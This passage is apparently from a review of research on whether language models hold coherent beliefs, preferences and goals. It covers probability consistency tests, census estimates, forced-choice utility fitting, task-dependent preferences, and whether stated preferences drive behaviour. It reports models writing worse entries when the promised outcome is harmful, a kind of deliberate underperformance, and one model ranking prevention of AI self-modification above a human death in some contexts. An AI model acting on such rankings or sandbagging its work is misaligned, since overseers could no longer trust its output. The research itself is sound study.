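Another way to look for inconsistency is to ask several questions whose answers constrain one another. Potash's comparison of direct and implied probabilities relies on one such constraint. The overall chance of an event $E$ must equal the average of its chances in the possible cases $c$, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$P(E) = \sum_c P(E \mid c)\,P(c).$$

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them is careful with probability 0.258 and otherwise careless. The probability of closure is 0.114 if this source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$. Potash asked for each number in a separate call.

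GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the direct answer and the sum, at less than two percentage points. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had a gap that persisted across three wordings and Potash could distinguish from zero. Most of these gaps were positive on some items and negative on others, so no single correction would remove them. But the intervals were wide because this part of the test covered only 57 items.

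Potash also compared wordings of the same item that led a model to reason for longer or shorter. Reasoning length was not associated with gap size in any of the seven models. In Hägele and colleagues' exam data, by contrast, longer attempts at the same question had a higher variance share, but gap size and variance share need not change together.

In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) used an even simpler constraint. The United States census divides each tract, a small statistical area, into block groups, so the block groups' populations must add up to the tract's. The researchers asked for population estimates for 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and their 89 block groups, one area at a time.

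To measure how much of the mismatch was noise, the first study simulated a coherent version of each model. It adjusted the model's average estimates until they added up exactly, then added back the observed deviations between runs. For the two main models, noise alone produced a typical mismatch of about 5% to 6%. The actual mismatches were 12.0% and 12.6%, and none of 1,000 simulations produced a mismatch that large. A second study of 300 tracts, with its predictions fixed in advance, found the same excess mismatch in all three models tested.

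Sixty of those tracts contain only one block group, so the tract and the block group are the same place. The models still gave estimates 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group. This effect would appear as bias if researchers compared each estimate with the true population, and repeating either prompt wouldn't reveal that the two answers conflict.

As GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its answers became more repeatable but not more coherent. The typical difference between two runs on the same tract fell from 12.0% to 8.5%, while the mismatch between its answers for tracts and block groups rose slightly, from 12.0% to 13.4%. Lower variance therefore doesn't imply that a model's answers are consistent with each other.

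A persistent mismatch also doesn't imply conflicting aims. Shah and colleagues attribute the one they found to the models pulling uncertain estimates towards a typical size for that kind of area. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the total is too high for tracts with many block groups and too low for tracts with few. Ordinary regression formulas that estimated one area at a time produced the same error. Coherence tests like these can rule out random noise as the full explanation, but here the remaining inconsistency comes from a sensible response to missing information. Both studies also test beliefs about the world, and a system can have consistent beliefs without pursuing any goal.

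### Do forced choices reveal preferences?

Preferences are closer to goals than population estimates are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives in a particular country. They fitted the choices with Thurstone's model, which places outcomes on a single scale and treats inconsistencies as random fluctuation. The fit was better for more capable models, and *Utility Engineering* concludes that coherent value systems emerge with scale. This does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis that more intelligent systems are less coherent, because a model's choices can fit a single scale better even as inconsistency causes a larger share of its remaining exam errors.

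A model forced to choose between two countries must name one even if it has no preference, and a weak association with a country's name could tip the choice the same way every time. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option in *Randomness, Not Representation*, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Either indifference or training that discourages a model from ranking human lives would explain that result. In both cases, the forced choices overstate how willing the model is to act on a ranking.

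*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers a better version of A to B. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. They had the model choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and unrelated outcome, they checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

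When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell when compared against the unrelated outcomes. Larger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning turned off, the figure was 25% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Reasoning raised all three by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered the figure for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

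This criterion is very sensitive to noise. Suppose a model firmly prefers the unrelated outcome to all seven versions but picks the ladder outcome by mistake in 2% of trials. With 20 independent trials per version, only about 11% of its sequences would never fall, even though its preferences are coherent. The real trials ran at temperature 0, which should make mistakes rarer but doesn't remove all variation. Ajayi and colleagues describe a simulation that would estimate the effect of noise but report no results from it.

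One argument against pure noise is that it would affect all topics equally, whereas the failures were most common for religion and personal freedom. However, noise has a larger effect when two options are close in value, which may happen more often on some topics than others. The religion category contained only one ladder, and personal freedom only three. The results show that a good fit to one set of choices doesn't guarantee orderly choices among altered options, but it is unclear how much of the disorder reflects unstable preferences.

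### Preferences that depend on the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, compared the effects of noise and context. They embedded pairwise choices in different writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script) and in a neutral version with no task. In a test that ranked countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy, changing the task significantly altered 37% of the comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature. This is good evidence that the task has a regular effect beyond sampling noise.

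They then fitted Thurstone's model to choices among 50 outcomes, separately for each task. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Comparisons between individual outcomes were less stable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

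The relative value of two outcomes also changed across the five contexts. For a typical pair, the largest ratio of their values was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the real change, because noise alone would make the largest and smallest of five estimates differ.

As with wording, a test that uses only one context counts that context's effect as bias. But a preference that depends on the task isn't necessarily incoherent. A person may write differently for a teacher than for an online forum while keeping the same aims, and a model may be predicting what each audience expects. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants. Either way, preferences measured in one context are a poor guide to behaviour in another.

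### From stated preferences to behaviour

Even a stable preference might not influence what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted the models' preferences over outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, and the fitted values correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

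Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since urging the model to do its best produced entries that won 76.8% of the time. Neither larger differences in fitted value nor letting the models reason before writing essays raised the win rate for highly ranked outcomes.

The fitted preferences were consistent and predicted further choices, but they didn't motivate better work. Low variance on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a goal that would guide behaviour elsewhere. This experiment tests only one way a preference could matter, though. A model might doubt that a sponsor exists, or might act on a preference when choosing what to do but not when deciding how well to write. Entries did do worse when the promised outcome was harmful, winning only 40.5% of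 comparisons against entries with no promised outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the models produced worse work in response to harmful causes, which developers had probably trained them to avoid.

### Using abilities for a given goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures whether a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that the researcher assigns. Task scores alone can't show this, because a model that fails may lack the necessary ability or may have it and not use it.

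Suppose random actions score 20 on a task, and a model could score 80, judging by tests of its separate skills. If it scores 50, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so it has used half of its relevant ability. Another model that scores 50 because its skills allow no more has used all of its ability. The two models could have the same accuracy and variance share. Across four tasks, Everitt and colleagues found that most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

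*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may come from limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The researchers altered an agent's environment without changing the task's difficulty, and the agent's goal-directed behaviour held up. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task did affect it. They also examined the model's internal activations for information about the goal, which can provide evidence unavailable from repeated answers.

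When the goal is assigned, these methods come closer than the variance share does to measuring whether a system adapts its means to an end. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may make avoidable errors, stop too early, or use the same abilities to pursue a goal nobody assigned. To test the last possibility, researchers would need to specify an alternative goal and a situation in which pursuing it leads to a different outcome from pursuing the assigned one.
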